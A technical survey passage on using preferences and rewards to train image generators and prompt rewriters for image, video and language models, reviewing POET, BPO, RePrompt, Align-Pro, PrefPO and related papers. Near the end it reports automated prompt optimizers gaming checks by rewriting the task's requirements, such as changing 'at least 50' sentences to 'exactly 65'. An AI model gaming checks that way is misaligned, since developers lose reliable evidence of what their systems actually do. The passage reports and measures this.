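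A KL penalty limits damage that none of the judges measures. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for GenEval with and without one and scored its pictures for other prompts:

| Training | GenEval | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| With KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The penalty preserved quality without lowering the final GenEval score, but training took longer. When PickScore was the reward, leaving out the penalty didn't lower the quality scores, but the pictures converged on a single style and were almost identical even with different starting noise. Scores for individual pictures don't show this, so developers also have to compare several pictures for the same prompt. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty and left it out by default, though their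 FLUX results suggest that this is risky with a single judge.

Hong and colleagues instead built ArtifactReward, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model instructed to look for unrealistic flaws. An automatic procedure refined the instruction using about 200 labeled pictures. The model chose the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised the realism score on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

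## Training a model to write prompts for an image or video generator

Image and video generators mostly learn from long, detailed captions, but their users often type only a few words. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompt-A-Video* that vision-language models wrote the detailed training captions for video generators such as Open-Sora and CogVideoX. A short request is unlike those captions and leaves most of the picture undecided, so a prompt rewriter turns it into a description that the generator handles better.

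A better prompt is sometimes a shorter one. In *JustLLMGRPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a chest X-ray generator whose prompts came from radiologists' reports. These reports express doubt and compare the patient with earlier scans, which a single image can't show. A language model with no special training rewrote the prompts, cutting their average length from 59.7 tokens to 35.9 and using words such as "unchanged" and "likely" less often. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real X-rays fell from 54.2 to 27.6.

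### The judge looks at the picture

Let x be the user's request, p a prompt from the rewriter π, and G(p, ε) the picture that the frozen generator makes from p and random noise ε. Training looks for the rewriter that maximizes

E[R(G(p, ε), x)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where R is the judge's score and the average covers requests, prompts and noise. In each step, the rewriter writes several prompts for a request, the generator renders them, and the judge compares the pictures. Only the rewriter's parameters change.

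The score depends on the picture and the original request x, not on the rewritten prompt p. If the judge checked the picture against p, the rewriter could score well by writing a prompt that is easy to match. For "three cats on a piano", it could write "a cat", and the picture would match p.

DPO trains the rewriter on pairs of prompts, labeled chosen and rejected according to which prompt's picture the judge preferred. The loss is the standard DPO loss for language models. The rewriter can compute the exact probability of a prompt it wrote, so this method avoids the approximations that DPO needs for a diffusion model. It also needs only finished pictures from the generator.

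### One random picture for each prompt

Judging prompts by their pictures adds noise, because a good prompt can produce a bad picture by chance. Suppose prompt A's pictures score half a point higher than prompt B's on average, and the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. With one picture per prompt, A's picture scores higher only 64% of the time, so more than a third of such pairs are labeled wrongly. Averaging the scores of four pictures per prompt raises the figure to 76%, but requires four times as much rendering.

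A remedy that needs less compute is to render all the prompts for one request from the same starting noise. Some of the luck is then common to all the pictures and cancels out when they are compared. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance, A wins 69% of the time with no extra pictures. Cai and colleagues use shared noise, and so does *GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which trains a prompt writer for graphic design.

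Picking the best and worst of several pictures doesn't remove the problem, since which picture comes out best is partly due to luck. But these errors are random and mostly weaken the signal without biasing it, so training on many requests can make up for them.

### POET's two algorithms

In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a rewriter with DPO and no SFT. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, with separate instructions for each of three criteria. The first is image quality, including plausible bodies, shadows and reflections. The second is the overall match to the request, which the judge first breaks into questions. For example, "four apples on a table" becomes separate questions about the number of apples, the table and where the apples are. The third is physical details, meaning counts, positions, and whether each color or size belongs to the right object.

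The first algorithm selects a preference pair for one request:

1. Render one picture from each candidate prompt.
2. Show every pair of pictures to each of the three judges twice, once in each order.
3. Each time, give the preferred picture one point and take one from the other. A tie changes nothing.
4. Add up each picture's points. The prompt with the highest total becomes the chosen output and the one with the lowest total the rejected output.

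Three candidates form six ordered pairs, so three judges make 18 judgments. Each picture appears in four of the six ordered pairs and therefore in 12 judgments, which means that its score can range from −12 to 12. Suppose the judges decide as follows:

| Judge | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | A twice | A twice | B twice |
| Overall match | One win each | A twice | B twice |
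| Physical details | Tie twice | A twice | B twice |

Picture A scores 8, B scores 4 and C scores −12. The prompt behind A becomes the chosen output, the prompt behind C becomes the rejected one, and training doesn't use the prompt behind B. When comparing A with B, the overall-match judge picked whichever picture came first, but showing the pair in both orders cancelled out that bias.

All 18 judgments concern the same three pictures. More votes make the ranking of those pictures more reliable, but they can't show when a good prompt happened to produce a poor picture. The three judges are also one model with different instructions, so they may overlook the same things.

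The second algorithm is the iterative DPO loop described earlier, with the current rewriter as the reference model in each round. The first algorithm supplies one pair for each request in a fresh batch. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 requests per round, five candidates per request, six rounds and β = 0.1. Each request therefore takes five pictures and 60 judgments, or 600,000 judgments per round. Because the reference model changes each round, the penalty limits how far the rewriter moves in one round but not overall.

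### What POET's rewriter learned

With the users' original prompts, the generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.70 on GenEval, the object-detector benchmark described earlier. An untrained Llama 3 70B rewriter raised the score to 0.73, or 0.74 with detailed instructions and example rewrites. Training the same model raised it to 0.79. Nearly half of the total improvement therefore came from asking a capable language model to rewrite the prompts, without training it. Most of the improvement was in placing objects correctly, where the score rose from 0.22 to 0.54 with examples and 0.58 after training. The examples lowered the score for getting each object's color right from 0.49 to 0.41, while training raised it to 0.56.

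A small rewriter can work nearly as well as a large one. On FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the generator, the original prompts scored 0.67, compared with 0.73 for prompts from a trained rewriter with 3 billion parameters and 0.75 for prompts from one with 70 billion.

Human judges also compared pictures made from the original and rewritten prompts, using requests from Pick-a-Pic. They preferred the rewritten version in 61.8% of comparisons for matching the request, 56.1% for aesthetics and 55.2% for quality. GPT-4o's figures were 65.8%, 56.1% and 52.3%. The rewrites therefore help by human judgment too, but only modestly for aesthetics and quality.

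Prompts grew steadily longer over the six rounds. The request "city skyline in visual novel" became a 22-word description after one round and a 39-word one after six. The rewriter added dusk, neon lights, anime characters and dialogue boxes, none of which the user had mentioned. Chen and colleagues observe that win rates rose with length. This doesn't show that length was the cause, and the X-ray prompts improved as they became shorter. After the sixth round, image quality and aesthetics began to decline while the match to the request kept improving. By then training had used the whole dataset once, so repeated requests may have contributed to the decline.

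The choice of judges matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues trained a second rewriter with aesthetics as a fourth criterion and had GPT-4o compare FLUX.1-schnell's pictures with those of DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI:

| Prompts | Quality | Aesthetics | Match to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.469 | 0.314 | 0.419 |
| Rewriter trained on three criteria | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.561 |
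| Rewriter with aesthetics added | 0.495 | 0.818 | 0.424 |

The added criterion raised the win rate for aesthetics from 0.476 to 0.818. It also lowered the win rate for matching the request from 0.561 to 0.424, which cancels nearly all of the improvement over the original prompts. The second rewriter often added objects and decoration that drew attention away from the main subject. One criterion out of four may have had this much influence because the judges of matching see little difference between two pictures that both match the request, while one of the pictures can always be prettier.

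### Prompts for video

Ji and colleagues had used DPO to train a rewriter for video generators a year earlier, but they began with SFT. To make the SFT examples, they had GPT-4o improve each prompt over four iterations. In each iteration, GPT-4o wrote three new versions, the video generator rendered them, and reward models scored the videos on seven qualities. GPT-4o then received the three best prompts and their scores as input for the next iteration. After the last one, the researchers kept the highest-scoring prompt that passed a threshold on every quality. This produced about 3,000 pairs of original and improved prompts for each generator, without human labels.

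Llama 3 was trained on these examples and then went through two rounds of DPO. It wrote five versions of each request, reward models scored the resulting videos, and the versions with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. The DPO stage used about 2,000 such pairs, and a third round didn't help.

VideoScore, a reward model for video, gave these average scores on unseen requests:

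| Prompts | Open-Sora 1.2 | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.116 | 2.989 |
| After SFT | 3.083 | 2.887 |
| After one round of DPO | 3.146 | 3.030 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 3.318 | 3.056 |

Imitating the improved prompts made the videos slightly worse, and all of the gain came from training on the comparisons. VideoScore also supplied part of the training reward, so these scores favor the trained rewriter. But three people compared videos for 100 requests from VBench, a separate benchmark, and preferred the trained rewriter's videos more often than those from the original prompts.

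The videos may have improved partly because they contain less motion. VBench's score for the amount of motion fell from 0.44 to 0.29 for Open-Sora and from 0.70 to 0.54 for CogVideoX. Ji and colleagues call the reduction negligible, based on what they saw and on VideoScore's motion ratings, which didn't fall noticeably. But the training rewards could plausibly have caused it, since a nearly still scene is easier to keep sharp and consistent.

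### Does each generator need its own rewriter?

Ji and colleagues also trained one rewriter on the pooled SFT examples for all their generators. They report, without numbers, that it performed worse, and conclude that each generator prefers different prompts. POET's results suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues trained a rewriter with each of four image generators and tested all four with two of the generators. These are the GenEval scores:

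| Generator used in training the rewriter | Tested with FLUX.1-schnell | Tested with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In both columns, the best rewriter was trained with a different generator. The differences between rewriters are small enough to be mostly chance, but every rewriter clearly beat the original prompts. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar transfer between generators. Its rewriter, trained with FLUX, raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.69 to 0.75 and that of an older generator, PixArt-Σ, from 0.54 to 0.62.

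The two findings may be compatible because the experiments differ. Ji and colleagues trained on a mixture of examples that could rewrite the same kind of request in conflicting ways, and a model that imitates such a mixture learns a compromise. Chen and colleagues moved a finished rewriter to another generator and mainly compared it with using no rewriter. Any generator trained on detailed captions should do better when a prompt specifies where each object is. A rewriter can therefore transfer well even if each generator works best with different prompts, as long as those differences matter less than this general benefit. Chen and colleagues give a related explanation, that image generators train on similar captions. Video generators may have less in common, but neither team tested that directly.

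Transfer can fail when a generator depends on a particular wording. Janus-Pro's GenEval score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with POET's rewrites, even though Chen and colleagues had trained that rewriter with Janus-Pro itself. Rewriting with examples also gave 0.68. Janus-Pro improved on two other benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to GenEval.

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this can happen. When they had an untrained language model rephrase GenEval's prompts without changing their meaning, Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 0.58 to 0.63. But the score of a version trained on GenEval-style prompts with Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, fell from 0.92 to 0.81. Poor rewriting is unlikely to explain the fall, because the same rewriter helped the original model. The trained version had apparently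 come to depend on the phrasing of its training prompts.

### Rewriters trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was used for prompt rewriting before DPO was. Hao and colleagues' Promptist (2023) used PPO to train GPT-2 to revise prompts for Stable Diffusion, with rewards for the image's beauty and its match to the original request. The revisions it learned were specific to still images, and in Ji and colleagues' tests it lowered the average VideoScore of Open-Sora, a video generator, from 3.116 to 2.959. Even with Stable Diffusion 1.4, it slightly lowered the human-preference score for photographs, while Ji and colleagues' own method raised it.

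RePrompt uses GRPO to train a rewriter that reasons about the scene before writing the prompt. For each request, the rewriter, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes four answers, each containing reasoning and a prompt, and FLUX renders the four prompts. Half of the visual reward comes from ImageReward and half from GPT-4V, a vision-language model. Other rewards favor the correct format and a length of 15 to 77 tokens, because some generators can't process longer prompts.

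This rewriter raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the same Qwen model before training and 0.72 for GPT-4. Its training requests followed GenEval's six templates with different objects, so they were similar to the benchmark's. Reasoning seems to help. Without SFT, reinforcement learning scored 0.72 with reasoning and 0.68 without it. Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that reasoning makes the reward less variable, but it holds only if the reasoning stays fixed, and in training the rewriter produces new reasoning for every attempt.

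Researchers disagree about the value of SFT. Chen and colleagues left it out because, in early experiments, it reduced the variety of prompts the rewriter tried and led to overfitting. In RePrompt, however, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.76, compared with 0.72 for reinforcement learning alone and 0.69 for SFT alone. RePrompt used 1,000 requests for reinforcement learning, while POET used about 60,000 for DPO, enough for even a 3-billion-parameter model to improve without examples. SFT may therefore be most useful when few requests are available for the second stage.

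*PromptEnhancer* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a much larger SFT stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several candidate prompts for each request, the Hunyuan generator rendered them, and professional annotators chose the prompt that produced the best picture. This produced 485,119 examples. GRPO then trained the 7-billion-parameter rewriter on about 50,000 further requests, using eight candidates per request. The reward model checks 24 kinds of detail, such as negation, counting, facial expressions and the position of written text.

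With the generator HunyuanImage 2.1 frozen, average accuracy across the 24 categories rose by 5.1 points. Counting improved by 15.0 points and surreal scenes by 17.2, while text layout fell by 0.7 and interaction without contact by 0.9. The paper presents the rewriter as suitable for any generator but tests it with only this one. The test also used the same categories as the training reward, so it measures how well the rewriter learned those skills more than how much users would like the pictures.

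The X-ray study helps separate the effect of training from the effect of rewriting alone. The untrained model's rewrites made the X-rays more realistic but lowered their measured match to the original prompts from 0.695 to 0.609. GRPO restored the match to 0.696 and kept the gain in realism, without making the prompts longer. It rewarded each rewritten prompt for improving on the image that the original prompt produced from the same starting noise. The scores don't establish that every medical finding is correct. Compared with the original prompts, recall fell from 0.614 to 0.498 while coverage rose from 0.548 to 0.588, though both measure how much of the variety in real X-rays the images reproduce.

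GDB-Reward trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn a structured description of a finished design, including its colors, text and layout, into a prompt. The reward averages eight kinds of measurement, such as whether the text is readable and the colors are right. After GRPO on 911 designs, the average rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with FLUX.1-dev and from 0.560 to 0.647 with the newer FLUX.2-dev. Better prompts thus brought FLUX.1-dev level with FLUX.2-dev's starting score, at least on the measurements used for training. On a separate test of whether the design still conveyed its intended message, the score barely changed for FLUX.1-dev and fell from 65.0 to 61.6 for FLUX.2-dev.

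### When to use pairs and when to use scores

Chen and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO because they consider comparisons between two pictures more reliable than scores given to each picture separately, and GRPO works best with a reliable score. They also cite Tong and colleagues' finding that DPO beat GRPO on familiar kinds of image prompts.

This is a stronger argument for asking the judge to compare than for choosing DPO, because a developer can choose the kind of judgment and the training method independently. POET's vote totals are scores, and GRPO could use them directly. In the example above, totals of 8, 4 and −12 would give advantages of 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, so GRPO would also learn from the middle prompt, which DPO discards. Conversely, Ji and colleagues had reward models score each video separately and then made pairs from the scores.

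As in training the generator itself, pairs suit a fixed set of comparisons, and scores suit results that a program can measure. Pairs also work better when a person or a prompted model is judging taste. DPO can reuse the same pairs several times, while GRPO needs new pictures for each batch, which matters when every output is a video that takes a lot of compute to generate. But DPO can still use more pictures in total. POET's six rounds took about 300,000, while RePrompt's reinforcement learning took about 12,000.

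The published results don't show which method trains a better rewriter, because the starting scores and rewriter sizes differ. On FLUX.1-dev, POET raised the score by 0.09, from 0.70 to 0.79, with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. RePrompt raised it by 0.10, from 0.66 to 0.76, with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter.

### Training the rewriter and the generator together

Cai and colleagues also used GRPO on the X-ray generator itself. This raised the images' measured match to the prompt to 0.816, much higher than with the rewriter, but the images became less realistic than before training and far less varied. The two runs used different amounts of computation and slightly different objectives, so the comparison doesn't show that training the rewriter is better in general. It suggests that the two kinds of training fail in different ways. Several teams have combined them.

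Two systems train one part at a time. *RealGen* (2025), which aims for realistic photographs, first trains the rewriter with the generator frozen, then trains the generator with the rewriter frozen. The rewriter learned to mention small imperfections and to add phrases such as "shot on iPhone". In the second stage, some short requests go to the generator without rewriting. *ThinkGen* (2025) also applies GRPO first to the language model, on several kinds of task, and then to the image generator. Freezing one part makes it clear which part caused a change in reward.

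PromptRL trains the prompt rewriter and the image generator at the same time, with no gradient passing between them. For each request, the generator makes some pictures from the original prompt and others from rewrites, and GRPO compares them all in one group. The rewriter learns only from pictures made with its own prompts. To be reinforced, a rewrite has to do better than the group average, which includes pictures from the original prompt. The generator learns from every picture, and keeping the original prompts in the mix prevents it from depending on the rewriter.

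The rewrites also make the generator's training more efficient. GRPO gets little training signal when the pictures in a group are nearly alike. In Wang and colleagues' examples, pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from a single prompt had a similarity of 0.92–0.93, compared with 0.58–0.72 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rewriting the prompt lowered the FLUX.1-dev figure to 0.84–0.85. Joint training needed less than half as many pictures as training the generator alone, and reached 0.97 on GenEval. GenEval also supplied rewards during training, so this score mostly shows how well the method optimizes a given target.

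*Think-Then-Generate* (2026) joins the language model and the image model more closely. Many generators use a language model to convert the prompt into numerical vectors. Here that language model first reasons about the request in words, and the vectors represent both the request and the reasoning. GRPO trains both models together, with a separate reward for each. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the system scored 0.79 on WISE, the benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

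## Training a model to rewrite prompts for a language model

Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons between chatbot answers. They record which answer people preferred, but not how the user could have asked for it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues used a language model to write that prompt, then trained a prompt rewriter on the results.

### From a better answer to a better request

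The method in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, or BPO, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) has four steps:

1. Take a request with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. Four public datasets supplied about 14,000 of these. Human judgments determined the preferences in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 determined them in the fourth, which made up about a third of the examples.
2. Have ChatGPT compare the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
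3. Have ChatGPT rewrite the request so that a model would answer more like the preferred example. The instructions forbid dropping information or adding detailed demands that the user didn't make.
4. Fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat to produce these rewrites from the original requests.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the preferred answer gives steps in order and warns against using bleach on wool. The rewritten prompt might ask for step-by-step instructions and any safety warnings.

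BPO uses preference pairs, but it trains its rewriter with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's rewrites, with no rejected rewrites to avoid. The researchers removed badly formatted rewrites but didn't test whether each remaining one led to a better answer, so the rewriter learns to imitate ChatGPT's rewrites whether or not they improve the answers.

### BPO against DPO

GPT-4 compared answers to the original and rewritten prompts on four test sets of 80 to 252 requests. With gpt-3.5-turbo as the generator, answers to the rewritten prompts won 54% of comparisons on average and lost 32%, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 10.1 points with GPT-4 as the generator and 8.8 with Claude 2.

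When gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without seeing any preference data, the gap was only 4.6 points. Cheng and colleagues credit the preference data for the difference, but this comparison also replaces a trained 7-billion-parameter rewriter with one not trained for the task, so the training could be part of the cause. A cleaner test would train the same small model on rewrites that ChatGPT produced without seeing the answers. The untrained rewriter's average also includes large differences between test sets, since it did nearly as well as BPO on one and lost to the original prompts on another.

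The researchers also compared BPO with PPO and DPO on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. Each figure below is the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| DPO against the original | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
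| BPO and DPO together against the original | +29.1 | +32.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

BPO's leads over DPO of 0.2 and 0.9 points are effectively ties, although the paper's abstract says that BPO can outperform DPO. The leads also depend on giving the four test sets equal weight, even though one has 80 requests and another has 252. If every request counts equally, BPO trails DPO by about 2.5 points on the smaller model and 1 point on the larger.

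Prompt rewriting and DPO work well together. Rewriting the prompts for a model already trained with DPO improved its answers by another 11 to 13 points, so a developer who can fine-tune the generator can use both.

All of these judgments came from AI models. Claude v1.3, the second judge, gave the combination a smaller lead over the original, of 22.2 points for the 7B model and 20.4 for the 13B. The researchers told GPT-4 to ignore length but didn't adjust the win rates for it. This matters because BPO often adds requests for explanations and more detail, which can make responses longer.

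BPO also has trouble with long passages and mathematics, which were scarce in its training data. It tends to alter the passage as well as the instruction when asked to improve a summarization request. The researchers say it seems not to have learned how to improve mathematical prompts, though they report gains on the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions in their test sets.

The rewriter can also improve the generator itself by improving its training data. The researchers used it to rewrite the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public SFT dataset, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer them. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the new data beat one trained on the original data by 53.8 points. With only 1,000 of the new examples, the lead was still 36.5 points.

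### Learning which rewrites work

A rewriter trained with DPO needs pairs of prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained these in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* by testing rewrites. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 100 versions of each question, and a frozen copy of the same model answered them all. Automatic measures then compared each answer with the answer to the original question.

A rewrite counts as better if its answer is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. It counts as worse if the reverse is true. Suppose the original answer contains half the required facts and one false statement:

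| Rewrite | Required facts in the answer | False statements | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | Better |
| B | 50% | 2 | Worse |
| C | 70% | 2 | Unused |

Rewrite C produces a more complete answer but also another false statement, so it gets neither label. This rule discards some rewrites, but it removes the need to decide how many facts make up for one error.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring of the better rewrites and paired each with randomly chosen worse ones. The random choice gives DPO both easy and difficult pairs. K-QA, a set of medical questions, yielded up to 200 pairs per question, so only 101 training questions produced about 20,000 pairs. Performance declined with more pairs than that, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

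They trained a separate rewriter for each of three datasets and tested each rewriter with six models. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which had supplied the training answers, and GPT-4o, which had not. Higher numbers are better, except for contradictions.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, original | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter | GPT-4o, original | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
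| K-QA, required facts | 0.457 | 0.426 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.526 | 0.625 |
| K-QA, contradictions | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| OASST1QA, reward-model score | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.910 |

Without training, the rewriter sometimes made the answers worse. After training, it raised the scores for required facts, truthful and informative answers, and human preference with all six models, although some gains were tiny. The K-QA test set has only 50 questions, so GPT-4o's drop in contradictions from 0.28 to 0.24 means two fewer contradictions in total. The same kinds of automatic measures labeled the training pairs and scored the tests, and no person judged the answers.

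The rewriters transferred better between models than between kinds of question. The rewriter trained on OASST1QA, a set of general chatbot requests, lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 0.740 to 0.716. With the rewriter trained on TruthfulQA, answers to the medical questions contained fewer contradictions but left out more of the required facts. A developer can therefore probably reuse a rewriter with a different model, but should retest it when users start asking different kinds of questions.

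*FIPO* (2024) also trains a rewriter on chosen and rejected prompts. During training, the rewriter's input includes the original prompt and, optionally, the model's answer to it and the correct answer. Because these answers are optional, the method can also handle requests that contain only a prompt. The aim is to improve the answers of any model that receives the rewritten prompts.

### How close can a rewriter come to fine-tuning?

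In *Align-Pro*, Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compare the best possible rewriter for a frozen model with RLHF on the model itself. Let ρ(p | x) be the probability that the rewriter turns request x into prompt p, and let π_F be the frozen model. The user receives answer y with probability

Σ ρ(p | x) π_F(y | p),

where the sum runs over all prompts p. The training objective has the same form as for image prompts, with λ as the price of departing from a reference rewriter, ρ_ref. The optimal rewriter, ρ*, therefore gives each prompt a probability proportional to ρ_ref(p | x) exp(R(x, p) / λ), where R(x, p) is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to p, scored against the original request x.

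The main theorem limits how far this rewriter can fall short of π*, the optimal generator under RLHF. The difference in average reward is at most

r_max TV(π*, π_F) + r_max E[TV(π_F(· | x), π_F(· | p))] − λ KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref),

averaged over requests, where r_max is the highest possible reward and p in the middle term comes from the reference rewriter. TV is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The expression adds the distance between the frozen model and its fine-tuned version to the change in answers caused by the reference rewriter, then subtracts a term for what the rewriter gains from training.

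Suppose every request has a good answer worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The frozen model gives the good answer 50% of the time with the original request and 70% with the best rewrite, while RLHF would raise the rate to 88%. The reference rewriter produces the best rewrite 10% of the time and otherwise copies the request. With λ = 0.05, training raises that 10% to 86%, and users get the good answer 67% of the time. The gap between RLHF and the trained rewriter is therefore 0.88 − 0.67 = 0.21, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.38 + 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.32.

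Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a rewriter can perform similarly to RLHF if its KL divergence from the reference reaches the sum of the two distances divided by λ, which would be 8 in the example. But a rewriter that always chose the best rewrite would have a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3, and would give the good answer 70% of the time. The theorem sets an upper limit on the gap but doesn't guarantee that the gap can be closed. The limit also becomes less informative as λ approaches zero, rising to 0.40 in the example while the true gap falls to 0.18.

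A rewriter could outperform RLHF if some prompt makes the frozen model give the desired answer often enough, because RLHF's KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to its usual answers to the original prompt. For example, a rewrite that produced the desired answer 95% of the time could beat the fine-tuned model's 88%.

The experiments used PPO to train two small rewriters, each with two frozen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On 100 requests from each of three datasets, GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten prompts with answers to the originals. The rewritten prompts came out ahead in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 9 to 44 points, and tied 46–46 in the other. The baseline had no rewriter, so the results don't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of asking a language model to rewrite the prompts.

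### Training a rewriter on scores

In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small models to improve one instruction for a whole task, such as "Answer the question". Llama 3.1 8B then carried out the task. Half of the reward depended on its answers and half on an AI judge's opinion of the prompt itself. Their comparisons include an untrained rewriter.

These are results for the rewriter Phi-4-mini. The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the others give an AI judge's scores out of 5.

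| Task | Original instruction | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 56.3 | 48.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.4 | 11.9 | 83.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 3.37 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| SciTLDR (summaries of scientific papers) | 3.18 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

On GSM8K, the trained rewriter's large gain over the untrained one seems to be mostly due to how bad the untrained rewriter's prompt was. The original instruction was the single word "SOLUTION", which the untrained rewriter turned into an unrelated request for a Python function that adds up even numbers. The trained rewriter asked for a step-by-step solution and beat the original instruction by only 1.2 points.

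Training a Llama 3.2 3B rewriter raised its scores on Natural Questions but lowered them on both summarization tasks. A mistake in a task-wide instruction affects every request. For example, one Phi-4-mini training run produced a prompt asking for a family-friendly joke, so the model told jokes instead of summarizing the news.

SFT before reinforcement learning also lowered Phi-4-mini's scores, from 59.2% to 55.5% on Natural Questions and from 83.6% to 70.5% on GSM8K. Savolainen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They conclude that the gains are not yet consistent enough to justify training and running a rewriter.

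### Using comparisons to search for a prompt

A developer with a single task can also search for a good prompt without training a model. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) starts with a small pool of prompts. In each round, GPT-4o answers two prompts from the pool, and GPT-5 compares the answers without seeing the prompts and explains its choice. GPT-5 then uses this feedback to revise the losing prompt, and the revision is added to the pool.

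On nine difficult reasoning tasks, this search achieved an average accuracy of 87.5% when the judge was given the correct answers. Without them, it achieved 83.9%, barely above the 82.9% from a standard technique, a prompt with three worked examples. The basic prompt scored 71.3%. On one task where GPT-5 itself often failed, adding more unlabeled examples didn't improve accuracy, probably because the judge couldn't identify the right answers.

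Singhal and colleagues also tested prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. After the search, 82.4% of the prompts passed all 20 attempts, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, an existing method that revises a prompt using written criticism.

Some prompts passed by changing the task. For example, TextGrad changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". An AI judge flagged such manipulation in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. But it also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either rate. The researchers suggest that PrefPO manipulates less because it revises only the losing prompt, which gives bad changes fewer chances to build up.

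*Towards Spec Learning*, by Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), turns 20 preference pairs into a written specification. One language model proposes rules that explain the preferences. The method merges similar rules, tests them on other pairs and ranks them. Another model then combines the best rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words. The researchers compared this prompt with DPO on about 1,000 pairs, using Qwen 2.5 32B as the generator. An AI judge preferred the answers generated with the specification to the DPO model's answers 75% of the time, averaged over seven datasets.

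That figure is hard to reconcile with the win rates against the unmodified model, which were 70% for the specification and 71% for DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two methods with those win rates would be about even with each other. Krishnan and colleagues report that the judge's preferences among the three versions were circular for 13–25% of requests, so a single ranking doesn't describe them well. They also chose the best rule-writing model for each dataset after seeing the results. With the same model throughout, the average win rate over DPO was 69–71%.

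The specification did worst on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which covers all kinds of requests. It won 55% of comparisons with the unmodified model, close to chance, while DPO won 70%. Twenty pairs may be enough when a few rules explain the preferences, as in reviewing code for security flaws. On that task, an AI judge picked the preferred answer 67% of the time when it counted how many rules each answer satisfied, and 45% of the time without the rules. When the preferences don't fit into a few rules, DPO has the advantage of not needing written rules.

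The best prompt can also depend on how many answers the developer plans to sample. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions. Prompt 1 leads to a correct answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% on the other, while prompt 2 succeeds 62% of the time on both. Prompt 1 is better for a single answer, averaging 65%. But taking a majority vote over several answers helps only on questions where most answers are correct, and it hurts where most are wrong, as on the first question with prompt 1. With a vote over ten answers, prompt 1's average falls to about 63% and prompt 2's rises to about 77%.

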